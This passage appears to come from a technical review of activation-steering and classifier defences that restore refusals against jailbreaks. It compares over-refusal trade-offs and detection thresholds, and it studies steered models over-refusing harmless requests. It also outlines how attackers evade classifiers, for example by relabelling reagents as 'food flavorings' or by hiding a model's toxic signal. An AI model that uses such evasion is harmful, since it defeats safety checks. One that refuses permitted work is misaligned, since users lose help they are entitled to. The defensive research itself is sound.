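Borah, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) provide a more relevant test of harmless prompts in *Always Refuse*, a two-page paper on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They recorded activations at the first token of the reply and averaged them separately over about 3,900 safe and 3,900 unsafe prompts. During the first steps of generation, they added the difference between the two averages, scaled by a multiplier, at layer 20, where the two groups were furthest apart relative to their spread. The printed formula subtracts the unsafe average from the safe one, so adding the result should push the model towards compliance. Refusals rose instead, so either the formula's terms are reversed or the multiplier was negative.

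Their headline figures are a 52% better refusal rate and a 40% lower attack success rate. Both are relative changes. Refusals rose from 41.31% to 62.76% of prompts and attack success fell from 51.86% to 31.27%, so each moved by about 21 percentage points. The refusal rate also covers all 2,210 WildJailbreak evaluation prompts, of which 210 are harmless, so a wrongly refused harmless prompt counts as an improvement. The separate rates are more informative:

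| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Refusals, 2,000 harmful prompts | Refusals, 210 harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 45.1% | 5.2% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 49.9% | 6.7% |
| Always-on push | 68.6% | 7.1% |

This is the most favourable result for always-on steering in these studies, because the harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks. The push added only four refusals across 210 prompts, and the Wilson intervals (2.9% to 9.1% without it and 4.4% to 11.4% with it) largely overlap. The true increase could be larger, because the refusal count relies on stock phrases. The push also gave less protection than the best Jailbreak Antidote results, and a gentle push would explain both the limited protection and the small increase in refusals.

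Borah and colleagues report that the push works best when the harmful intent is explicit and fails more often on technical requests that have a plausible harmless reading, such as those about chemical mixtures. In their example of a success, the prompt asks for a novel about a fictional US president with an addiction, and the steered model replies that it cannot write a novel that depicts illegal substances. Some readers would call that refusal a mistake, since many published novels depict them.

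### The same kind of push in different models

Adding a fixed refusal direction can have very different side effects depending on the model. Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests in three ways: imitating example answers (SFT), imitating answers that include safety reasoning (Ra-SFT), and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers (ORPO). They then added a refusal direction at several layers and measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and accuracy on 200 MMLU questions.

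On the Llama model trained with SFT, accuracy fell from 35.5% without steering to 16.5% at α = 5 and 0.0% at α = 10. Random guessing on four-option questions would score about 25%, so the model had evidently stopped giving usable answers. Gemma's accuracy hardly changed. In its Ra-SFT version, steering the layers where the refusal direction was largest cut attack success by 18.8 points, compared with 5.8 points for steering the layers with the greatest causal effect on refusal. In Qwen3-8B trained with SFT, the corresponding cuts were 28.2 and 10.8 points, but the first choice of layers also made MMLU accuracy collapse. The effect of steering therefore depends on which layers are steered as well as how strongly.

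The same study tested the models without steering on XSTest and on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests run both plainly and through six kinds of jailbreak. Gemma trained with ORPO gave no harmful answers on StrongREJECT but refused 31.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 0.4% for the base model. With Ra-SFT, attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time and the model refused 0.8% of the safe prompts. But on WildJailbreak, attacks succeeded 38.6% of the time against Ra-SFT and 3.4% against ORPO. Training can therefore produce a trade-off similar to steering's. These figures don't show how steering towards refusal affects responses to XSTest, and the main steering results cover only WildJailbreak and MMLU.

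In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) measured refusals of harmless prompts under steering. Their main method trains a model so that its activations on a jailbroken request match those on the plain request at the few template tokens just before the reply. They average the difference between the trained and untrained models' activations at those tokens, rescale it to length one, and add it to the untrained model as a steering direction.

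| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 100.0% | 20.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 | 99.0% | 56.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 10 | 72.4% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 10 | 33.7% | 5.1% |

The two Qwen models refuse nearly all jailbreaks at their highest settings, but the smaller one refuses almost three times as many harmless prompts as the larger. Gemma has a low rate of false refusals, but its defence is weak, and stronger pushes made it return empty replies. Phi-4-reasoning already returned some empty replies at α = 10, so its figures are less certain. Shah and colleagues counted refusals by their opening words, and they don't describe the harmless prompts as alarming or jailbreak-like, so false refusals could be more common on difficult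 prompts. The result on Qwen3-8B at α = 5 is still encouraging, because a fixed push restored most refusals with no false refusals on 98 harmless prompts, although the model still failed to refuse 38.8% of jailbreaks.

### What each step in strength costs

Bosco and Srinivasan's test on one component of Falcon-Mamba, which produced the broken text described earlier, also shows that over-refusal rises with the strength of the push. A push of twice the component's typical size cut attack success from 100.0% to 17.5% but raised over-refusal from 13.3% to 43.3%.

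| Increase in strength | Fall in attack success | Rise in over-refusal | Fall per point of over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 22.5 points | 6.7 points | 3.4 points |
| 1 to 2 | 60.0 points | 23.3 points | 2.6 points |

The second step stops far more attacks, but it also causes slightly more refusals of harmless prompts for each percentage point drop in attack success. A further increase to 4 mostly produces broken text, so the curve can't continue to zero attack success. The percentages are consistent with samples of 40 attacked and 30 harmless prompts. With so few harmless prompts, the confidence intervals for 13.3% (5.3% to 29.7%) and 43.3% (27.4% to 60.8%) just overlap, so the curve gives only a rough idea of how many more harmless prompts are refused.

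A defender can reply that few real prompts sound alarming. If one request in 100 did, over-refusing those requests 30 percentage points more often would add three wrong refusals per 1,000 requests, provided ordinary requests were unaffected. That might be acceptable for a public chatbot, but the same people would keep getting those refusals. Nguyen and colleagues cite evidence that safety-trained models over-refuse most in critical security tasks such as system hardening and malware analysis.

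### Steering away from refusal

If one direction controls both over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests, steering against it should reduce over-refusal but make jailbreaks succeed more often. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested this in four models. They compared five steering methods meant to make the models answer harmless prompts that sound harmful, and designed the training to preserve refusals of harmful ones. They then tested 100 harmful requests, both alone and with each of 25 jailbreak texts placed in front, which gave 2,500 jailbreak prompts. The scores below are Llama Guard 2's safety ratings, where 1 is safest, and the ranges cover the five methods.

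| Model | Plain requests, before | Plain requests, after | Jailbroken requests, before | Jailbroken requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25 to 0.36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 to 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44 to 0.50 |

Safety on jailbroken requests fell in all 20 combinations of model and method, while safety on plain requests mostly held steady. One of the methods computes separate directions for over-refusal and true refusal, then removes from the over-refusal direction whatever the two share. On Llama-3.1-8B, this method lowered safety by 0.03 points on plain requests and 0.25 points on jailbroken ones.

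Goyal and Daumé explain the difference by plotting activations from Qwen. Plain harmful requests lie far from harmless ones, while jailbroken requests lie close to them, so a moderate push towards compliance affects the jailbroken requests but not the plain harmful ones.

The same geometry limits a push towards refusal. As in the two-number example near the start, steering adds the same amount to every prompt's score, so it has the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. The overlap between the scores of jailbroken and harmless prompts therefore determines which combinations of attack success and over-refusal are possible. In this simple picture, an always-on defence still depends on a kind of detector, because the model's own score for a prompt determines whether it refuses. Real models are more complicated because their later layers respond to the push differently depending on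 the prompt.

One result suggests the overlap is small in some models. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their overcautious ORPO version of Gemma away from refusal, over-refusal on XSTest fell from 31.2% to 20.4%, and attack success rose only slightly. Attacks very rarely succeeded on that model before steering, so its jailbroken prompts may have been far enough from the refusal threshold to stay refused.

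### Sparser, weaker or better-aimed pushes

Defenders of always-on restoration can respond to this trade-off by changing fewer coordinates, as Jailbreak Antidote does. Masking the other coordinates changes the direction of the push, and the new direction might separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts better than the full one. But the masked push is still the same for every prompt, and nobody in these studies has tested one on a set such as XSTest. There is also a limit to how few coordinates can be changed. Changing only 0.5% of them did too little, and Swain and Dutta found that restoring a single safety feature rarely brought refusal back.

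The evidence better supports a lower strength. The Qwen3-8B result at α = 5 and the small increase in over-refusal in *Always Refuse* both show that a moderate push can restore many refusals with few measured side effects. Operators would have to accept that a substantial share of attacks still succeeds, or combine the push with safety training so that it has fewer attacks to stop. Shen and colleagues tried the combination on two models with extra safety training, and attack success fell from 23.0% to 0.4% on a version of Llama-3-8B and from 35.8% to 16.4% on a version of Gemma-2-9B. Most of the gain on Llama came from the push, which lowered attack success to 0.6% on the ordinary version of the same model.

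Better directions help stop attacks. Bosco and Srinivasan compared directions estimated from a layer's fresh output with directions estimated from the residual stream, using pushes of equal size in the residual stream. With the direction from the fresh output, attack success was 6.0% on Falcon-Mamba and 23.0% on Mistral-7B. With the direction from the residual stream, it was 100.0% and 48.0%, and the replies broke down. Yet their always-on push, which caused refusals on most alarming-sounding prompts, also used a direction from the fresh output, so a direction that works well against attacks isn't necessarily selective. The similar trade-offs along eleven kinds of refusal direction, described earlier, also suggest this.

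Removing what the jailbreak adds may be more promising than pushing harder towards refusal. Against a strong role-play attack on Mistral-7B, Bosco and Srinivasan reduced attack success from 97.0% to 77.0% by pushing the model towards refusal, and only to 96.0% by removing a direction associated with the adopted persona. Doing both reduced it to 5.0%. A harmless question with no persona should have little of the persona direction to remove, so removing it might interfere less with ordinary prompts. However, they ran the combination only behind a detector, and the benefit of removing the persona direction did not carry over to other attacks.

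## The case for acting only when a detector flags the prompt

Gated restoration is meant to avoid the over-refusal that an always-on push causes. Every prompt that the detector doesn't flag goes to the unmodified model, so the push can't add refusals or lower answer quality on those prompts, however strong it is.

The argument is strongest for a public assistant, where nearly all prompts are harmless. A defence that acts only on flagged prompts can raise over-refusal by at most the share of harmless prompts the detector flags. If the detector flags one harmless prompt in 1,000, the defence adds at most one wrong refusal per 1,000 harmless prompts, even with a push that makes the model refuse everything. The operator can therefore choose a strength that stops attacks without worrying about its effect on ordinary prompts. But the defence then depends on the detector's accuracy.

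### Conditional activation steering

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the gate that later papers most often compare against. Its method, CAST, uses two vectors at each layer. The behaviour vector v pushes the model towards refusal, and the condition vector c helps determine when to apply v.

To find v, Lee and colleagues attached typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry I can't") or of a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me") to 100 everyday instructions. They used 100 openings of each kind, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs, and averaged the activations over the opening words. To find c, they matched each of 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, covering 45 kinds of harm, with a random harmless instruction and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. In both cases they centred the data and kept the direction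 of greatest variation, much as Jailbreak Antidote does.

When a prompt arrives, the system computes how much of its activation h lies along c:

proj(h) = ((c·h) ÷ (c·c)) × c

s = cosine similarity of h and proj(h)

h′ = h + f(s) × α × v

Here f(s) is 1 if s is above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the push is either fully on or fully off. For some models, f(s) is instead 1 when s is below θ. If c is (1, 0) and h is (3, 1), the projection is (3, 0) and s is 3 ÷ √10, or 0.95. If h is (1, 3), s is 0.32. The projection lies along c, so s is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, and an activation pointing opposite to c scores as high as one pointing along it. In practice, Lee and colleagues first squeeze each entry of the projection into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function, which they found made the condition more predictable.

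A grid search chooses the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. The program records s for every training prompt at every candidate layer, tries each combination of settings, and keeps the one with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful prompts that the rule flags. Lee and colleagues search only the first half of the layers, and they choose by hand which layers to steer and how strongly. For Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the resulting rule is to steer when s at layer 7 is below 0.048. For Zephyr, the rule is to steer when s at layer 2 is above 0.558, so each model needs its own search. The system checks the condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition holds, the system adds v at the chosen layers for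 every token of the reply.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, which was also the source of their harmless training prompts.

| Model | Harmful refused: no steering | Harmful refused: always-on | Harmful refused: CAST | Harmless refused: no steering | Harmless refused: always-on | Harmless refused: CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
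| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8% | 100.0% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 96.4% | 2.2% |
| Danube 3 | 46.2% | 77.1% | 69.8% | 0.6% | 46.0% | 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 89.6% | 6.0% |
| Zephyr | 35.8% | 99.3% | 88.2% | 0.2% | 94.8% | 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% | 98.0% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 91.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 3.0% | 80.6% | 3.2% |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8% | 99.1% | 83.3% | 2.4% | 98.6% | 3.0% |

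Pushing only when the detector flagged a prompt removed nearly all the wrong refusals. On every model except the larger Qwen, it also let through some harmful prompts that the always-on push stopped, lowering the refusal rate by 7 to 16 points. If the flagged prompts were otherwise typical, the figures for Hermes imply that the detector flagged about 81% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of harmless ones.

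This was an easy test for a detector. The harmless prompts were everyday instructions with nothing alarming in them, and the harmful requests were plain ones rather than jailbreaks. The harmful training prompts were variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, so the test closely resembled the training data. Lee and colleagues used a trained classifier to identify refusals, but they also counted any reply containing a word such as "harm", "illegal" or "violence", which a compliant answer to a harmful request could easily include. The always-on column also shows results for a push strong enough to make most models refuse nearly everything, which nobody would deploy without a gate.

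Bosco and Srinivasan ran a version of CAST with their own detector on Falcon-Mamba. The detector kept over-refusal at the undefended 12.0%, but attacks with dictated openings succeeded 100.0% of the time, and only 10.5% of the replies to those attacks were coherent. Bosco and Srinivasan trace the failure to the steering direction, which CAST estimates in the residual stream.

A condition can cover a specific subject rather than harm in general. Lee and colleagues built separate vectors for subjects such as hate speech and legal opinions, and combined them in rules such as "refuse if either condition holds". Reversing a condition makes the model refuse everything outside one subject, which could limit a health assistant to health questions. This worked better for subjects that differ strongly from the rest, such as hate speech, than for legal opinions.

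### Other signals and other corrections

CAST can flag a harmful prompt even if the model would have refused it anyway. *SafeSwitch* (2025) tries to flag only the harmful prompts that the model would otherwise answer. It trains two small neural networks on the model's internal states, one to predict whether the instruction is safe and the other to predict whether the model will comply. Together they predict whether the reply will be unsafe. A plain phishing request that the model is about to refuse needn't be flagged, but the same request should be if disguising it as a prop for a novel would get the model to comply. When a prompt is flagged, SafeSwitch replaces the model's output head, which turns activations into word probabilities, with a modified version trained on GPT-4 refusals that explain what is wrong with the particular request.

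*JBShield* (2025) also combines two signals, but its second one detects the jailbreak itself. As *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) describes it, the detector uses a "toxic" direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a "jailbreak" direction that separates harmful requests with a jailbreak from the same kind of request without one. Each is the direction that accounts for most of the differences between paired activations at the last token. JBShield flags a prompt only if it exceeds a threshold on both. In principle, a harmless question in a jailbreak template falls below the toxic threshold and a plain harmful request falls below the jailbreak threshold, so both go to the unmodified model.

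That fits the problem of wrapped benign prompts well. However, the jailbreak direction and its layer are specific to one family of attacks, so the defender has to know which family to expect. Derya and Sunar also got past the detector with an attack designed to hide the toxic signal.

JBShield's correction strengthens the toxic concept in the activations and weakens the jailbreak concept. Average attack success rose to 12% without the strengthening and to 13% without the weakening. The weakening mattered more on Vicuna-13B, and the strengthening mattered more on Mistral-7B. Bosco and Srinivasan's role-play result on Mistral, described earlier, also supports doing both.

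In *InferAligner*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) extract safety vectors from a safety-aligned model and use them to change another model's activations when that model responds to harmful inputs. This could help a model that has lost some of its safety training through fine-tuning for a particular use, if the vectors have a similar effect in both models.

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, AAAI 2025) mainly aims to reduce over-refusal. It appends a compliant word such as "Sure" to the prompt and measures how the model's activation changes. It then takes the cosine similarity between this change and the average change on known harmful prompts, averaged over several layers. If the similarity is below a threshold, it steers the model away from refusal, and otherwise it steers the model towards refusal.

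On Llama-2-7B-chat, SCANS cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 58.0% to 9.2%, but it also cut refusals of the unsafe prompts from 100.0% to 93.5%. On Vicuna-7B, which has weaker safety training, it raised refusals of a separate set of 100 harmful questions from 76.0% to 98.0%. A gate that leaves unflagged prompts alone can't reduce the model's existing over-refusal in this way. But SCANS intervenes on every prompt, so unflagged prompts no longer get the normal model. If it classes a jailbreak as harmless, it steers the model towards compliance, and Goyal and Daumé found that such steering makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed. These tests don't measure that risk because their harmful questions weren't jailbreaks.

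### Linear probe or prototype

A prototype detector compares a prompt's activation with the average harmful activation and the average harmless one, and chooses the nearer. A linear probe learns a weight for each coordinate:

p(harmful) = σ(w·h + b)

The function σ converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. The two detectors are closely related. If μ₁ is the harmful average and μ₀ the harmless one, the difference between the squared distances is:

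|h − μ₀|² − |h − μ₁|² = 2h·(μ₁ − μ₀) + constant

A prototype detector is therefore a linear probe whose weights are fixed at the difference between the averages. A trained probe can give less weight to coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons, but it can also more easily learn accidental features of the training prompts, such as the wording of a template.

*ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compared three signals on prompts unlike those used to build them. CAST's threshold flagged many harmless mathematics problems, while a prototype detector called Latent Guard missed many harmful prompts. The paper's own signal, the cosine similarity to a refusal direction averaged across all layers, separated harmful from harmless prompts better, using a threshold of zero. But this signal measures how strongly the model already tends towards refusing, and many jailbreaks work by weakening that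 tendency, so it may miss the attacks that most need a correction.

Detection and steering usually need different directions. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their probe's direction identified harm well but didn't control refusal when they amplified it, so they steer with the difference of averages instead.

A probe needs little computation because it reuses activations the model has already produced. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Of some 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, about 1.4% succeeded against the best probe, almost as few as against a classifier fine-tuned from the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. But when both were set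 to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

### One decision per prompt or one per token

CAST checks the prompt once, before the reply begins, and so does Bosco and Srinivasan's gate. Bosco and Srinivasan explain that the words a model generates after a flagged prompt also score as harmful. A gate that checked every token would keep triggering on the model's own output and push whole replies towards refusal. A single check avoids this loop, but it misses harm that becomes visible only in the reply.

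Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses an output classifier that scores, at each token, how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The system ends the reply as soon as that score is too high, so it has no such loop. Checking each token therefore suits blocking much better than steering.

Repeated checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each token had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of triggering one, a 1,000-token reply would have about a 1% chance. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens during training, so one odd token can't trigger a flag. When the probe is in use, they switch to a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

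They also had to deal with labels that apply to a whole conversation. A harmful exchange may begin with perfectly harmless words, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those words as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token t by:

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) ÷ sum of exp(z(k)/τ) over all tokens k

In this formula, z is the smoothed score and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. With τ = 1, a token scoring 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one scoring −3. The probe then receives almost no penalty for scoring a harmless opening as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Smoothing and weighting each reduced attack success, and using both reduced it the most.

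### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, a developer can score a collection of harmless prompts and choose the value that only an acceptable share of them exceeds. For example, the four highest scores among 20 harmless prompts might be 0.81, 0.62, 0.55 and 0.40, while ten attacked prompts might score 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.70, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.31.

| False-positive rate allowed | Flag scores above | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks flagged |
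|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.81 | 0 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 1 of 20 | 8 of 10 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 2 of 20 | 9 of 10 |

Because attacks are rare, most prompts flagged at the 5% setting are harmless. If 10 of every 10,000 prompts are attacks, the detector flags 8 attacks and about 500 harmless prompts, so about 98% of flagged prompts are harmless. In a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, only 6% of flagged prompts would be harmless. CAST's search maximises F1 on a balanced set like this, which can select a threshold that is much too low for a public assistant.

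Verifying a very low false-positive rate takes many prompts. Even if the detector flags none of them, the upper end of the Wilson interval falls below 0.1% only after about 3,840 harmless prompts. The rate also depends on the kind of prompt. Anthropic set two of its systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and they refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production queries. The rate can also be higher on other prompts. Bosco and Srinivasan's detector flagged 21% of a difficult harmless set.

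Detectors should be compared at the same false-positive rate, since any detector can catch more attacks with a lower threshold. Bosco and Srinivasan did this when they built a detector for Falcon-Mamba from very few labelled prompts. At a 5.0% false-positive rate, a direction carried over from Llama caught 74.2% of harmful prompts of a kind absent from those labels, while a direction calculated from the labels alone caught 62.8%.

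### Blocking a flagged prompt

Steering may be unnecessary once the detector has flagged a prompt. A fixed refusal avoids the broken text and late compliance described earlier. It also sets a₁, the success rate of flagged attacks, to zero in the formula for attack success behind a gate. In the earlier Falcon-Mamba example, where the detector misses one attack in ten, this would lower attack success from 14.3% to 9.8%. Bosco and Srinivasan concede that their steering gate only matches a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector.

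Anthropic's classifiers are the most developed example of plain blocking. They cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted subjects, and used language models to generate training examples from it. One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply as it appears.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works on nearly all harmful questions in the field. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attempt seemed to succeed only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply. The prototype refused too many harmless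 requests, so they trained a more practical version. In automated tests, the system refused over 95% of jailbreaks with the new classifiers and 14% without them. The classifiers increased refusals on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Later attackers found a weakness in checking the prompt and reply separately. They could, for instance, have the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which makes a reply look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an "exchange classifier" that checks the reply together with the prompt. To reduce its cost, they then added a cheaper first stage that passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final system, the first stage is the linear probe. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the decision on those exchanges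 uses a combined score:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

| System | Computation relative to the older design | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100.0% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150.0% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
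| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal figure for the final system comes from a shadow deployment, which measures what a system would do without affecting users. It ran on a month of production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026. Only about one in 110 of the exchanges that reached the second stage would have ended in a refusal. The first stage can therefore flag many harmless prompts, since users normally still get an answer after a false alarm and the system just does some extra computation.

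Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the first paper's 0.38%, but that figure was an increase in refusals for a different system. In the table's fairer comparison, refusals fell only from 0.073% to 0.050%, and two of the intermediate systems refused even less. The large gain is in computation. The improvement in security is less certain, because the final system's vulnerability rate is based on a single serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attack queries. The 95% interval for that rate extends to 0.028 per 1,000, which is above the rate measured for the older design.

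These figures show that a gate can refuse very little real traffic. A gate against every kind of harm might refuse more, because few ordinary conversations come near the subject of chemical or nuclear weapons.

### Answers fitted to the request

When a detector flags a prompt, steering the model instead of returning a stock refusal means the reply can address the particular request. Someone who asks which chemicals produce a toxic gas might be planning harm or might want to clean a bathroom safely. A stock refusal treats both people the same way, but a steered model could decline to give a recipe and still explain which products to keep apart.

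Most steering methods don't deliver this automatically. Kwon and colleagues looked for short stock refusals, such as "I can't answer that", in the output of existing methods on Llama 3.1 and found them often. Their own method adds a second direction, the difference between refusals that offer an explanation and a safe alternative and refusals that offer neither. They remove the part that overlaps with the refusal direction, then change the two strengths as the reply progresses:

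refusal strength = starting value × (1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = starting value × (1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the current token and T is the maximum length of the reply. When i reaches a quarter of T, the push towards refusal has halved and the push towards an alternative has grown by half. The reply should therefore begin with a refusal and continue with useful information. Kwon and colleagues report more constructive replies to harmful requests on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, especially where the model would otherwise give a short refusal.

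When a model offers partial help, the supposedly safe alternative may itself contain harmful information, a risk that a fixed refusal avoids. Kwon and colleagues measure this risk as a leakage rate, the share of alternatives that are unsafe. If the detector flags a prompt by mistake, a refusal tailored to the prompt can also mislead the user with a false reason that a stock message would not include, as the steered model's warning about yoga would have done.

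Operators can also offer partial help without steering by sending flagged prompts to a weaker model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, by sending flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" initially triggered the switch. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that under 5% of sessions would trigger it, and reports researchers' complaints about false alarms. That figure can't be compared with the 0.05% above, because a session may contain many queries and Fable's filters also cover other subjects, including cybersecurity. But a wrongly flagged user still gets an answer from a capable model, so an operator can accept more false alarms than if each one ended in a refusal.

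## The case for varying the strength with the prompt

With a yes-or-no gate, a small error in the detector's score can wrongly turn the defence fully on or off. If the threshold is 0.50, a harmless prompt that scores 0.51 gets the full push towards refusal, and a jailbreak that scores 0.49 gets none. Graded restoration gives each about half the push. Most harmless prompts score much lower and get almost no push, while obvious attacks get nearly all of it.

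Half a push can be enough, because it adds to the model's own tendency to refuse. In the following made-up example, the model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 4. A full push adds 3 to that score, and the graded push adds 3 times the detector score.

| Prompt | Refusal score, no push | Detector score | With a gate at 0.50 | With a graded push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 3.0 | 0.45 | 3.0, answer | 4.35, refusal |
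| Harmless request | 1.5 | 0.55 | 4.5, refusal | 3.15, answer |

Unlike the gate, which gets both prompts wrong, the graded push gets both right even though the detector ranks them in the wrong order. The graded push works here only because the refusal scores rank the prompts correctly. If the jailbreak had lowered its refusal score to 2.0, the graded push would raise it to at most 3.5 with a detector score of 0.50, and the model would answer. A harmless request with alarming wording and a refusal score of 2.8 would end up at 4.45, and the model would refuse it.

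### AdaSteer

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, adjust two pushes to each prompt:

h′ = h + a × v + b × u

The vector v pushes towards refusal and u pushes towards compliance, with strengths a and b. Both come from harmful requests asked without a jailbreak, a few of which even a safety-trained model answers:

rejection direction = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

harmfulness direction = mean(harmless, answered) − mean(harmful, answered)

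The rejection direction comes from harmful prompts only, so it mainly captures whether the model refuses. The harmfulness direction comes only from prompts the model answered, so it mainly captures harm, though it points towards the harmless side despite its name. Zhao and colleagues needed only 15 answered harmful prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, 13 for Qwen2.5-7B and 5 for Gemma-2-9B, plus as many refused harmful prompts and as many answered harmless ones.

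A prompt's position along either direction is:

position = (h − mean(harmful, answered)) · direction

To fit a, Zhao and colleagues took harmful prompts that the model answers and recorded how strong a push each one needed before the model refused. Prompts further against the rejection direction needed a stronger push, and the relationship was nearly a straight line. To fit b, they took harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model wrongly refused and recorded how much push towards compliance each needed. They call the fit logistic regression, but the printed formulas are straight lines:

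a = w₁ × rejection position + c₁

b = w₂ × harmfulness position + c₂

Upper and lower limits on the push keep it from garbling the output on extreme prompts. A grid search then adjusts the lines using difficult OR-Bench prompts and four jailbreak templates that are not in the final test.

The averages below are for Llama-3.1-8B. GCG appends a machine-optimised suffix to the prompt, AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and OKTest is a set of safe questions that contain sensitive words.

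| Prompts | Rejection position | Strength a (refusal) | Harmfulness position | Strength b (compliance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN attacks | −74.8 | 0.22 | −17.4 | 0.03 |
| GCG attacks | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| XSTest and OKTest | −40.7 and −45.6 | 0.08 | 18.4 and 15.0 | 0.32 and 0.30 |
| AlpacaEval | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |

The push towards refusal is at least as strong on harmless prompts as on GCG attacks, but the harmfulness position also pushes harmless prompts towards compliance, which offsets it. By the printed formula, u is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction, so both pushes move the activation along the same line. When Zhao and colleagues removed the compliance push, Llama resisted attacks about as well as before, but the share of XSTest and OKTest prompts it answered fully dropped from 97.8% to 74.4%.

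Across seven kinds of attack, AdaSteer cut attack success from 61.9% to 8.1% on Llama, from 58.6% to 8.3% on Qwen and from 69.7% to 14.1% on Gemma. Over-refusal on XSTest and OKTest fell from 5.6% to 2.2% on Llama and from 13.8% to 7.2% on Gemma, but rose from 5.0% to 8.9% on Qwen. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts had similar harmfulness positions in Qwen, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the good defence there to tuning on the validation set.

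### AlphaSteer and the null space

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, compute the push from the prompt's own activation with a learned matrix Δ:

h′ = h + αΔh

They want Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction r for harmful ones.

Let B be a matrix whose columns are the activations from harmless prompts. The condition ΔB = 0 means that every row of Δ is at right angles to every harmless activation. The vectors with this property make up the null space of B. If P is the matrix that projects any activation onto this null space, then PB = 0. If Δ = TP, then ΔB = TPB = 0 for any matrix T, so T can be chosen to suit the harmful prompts.

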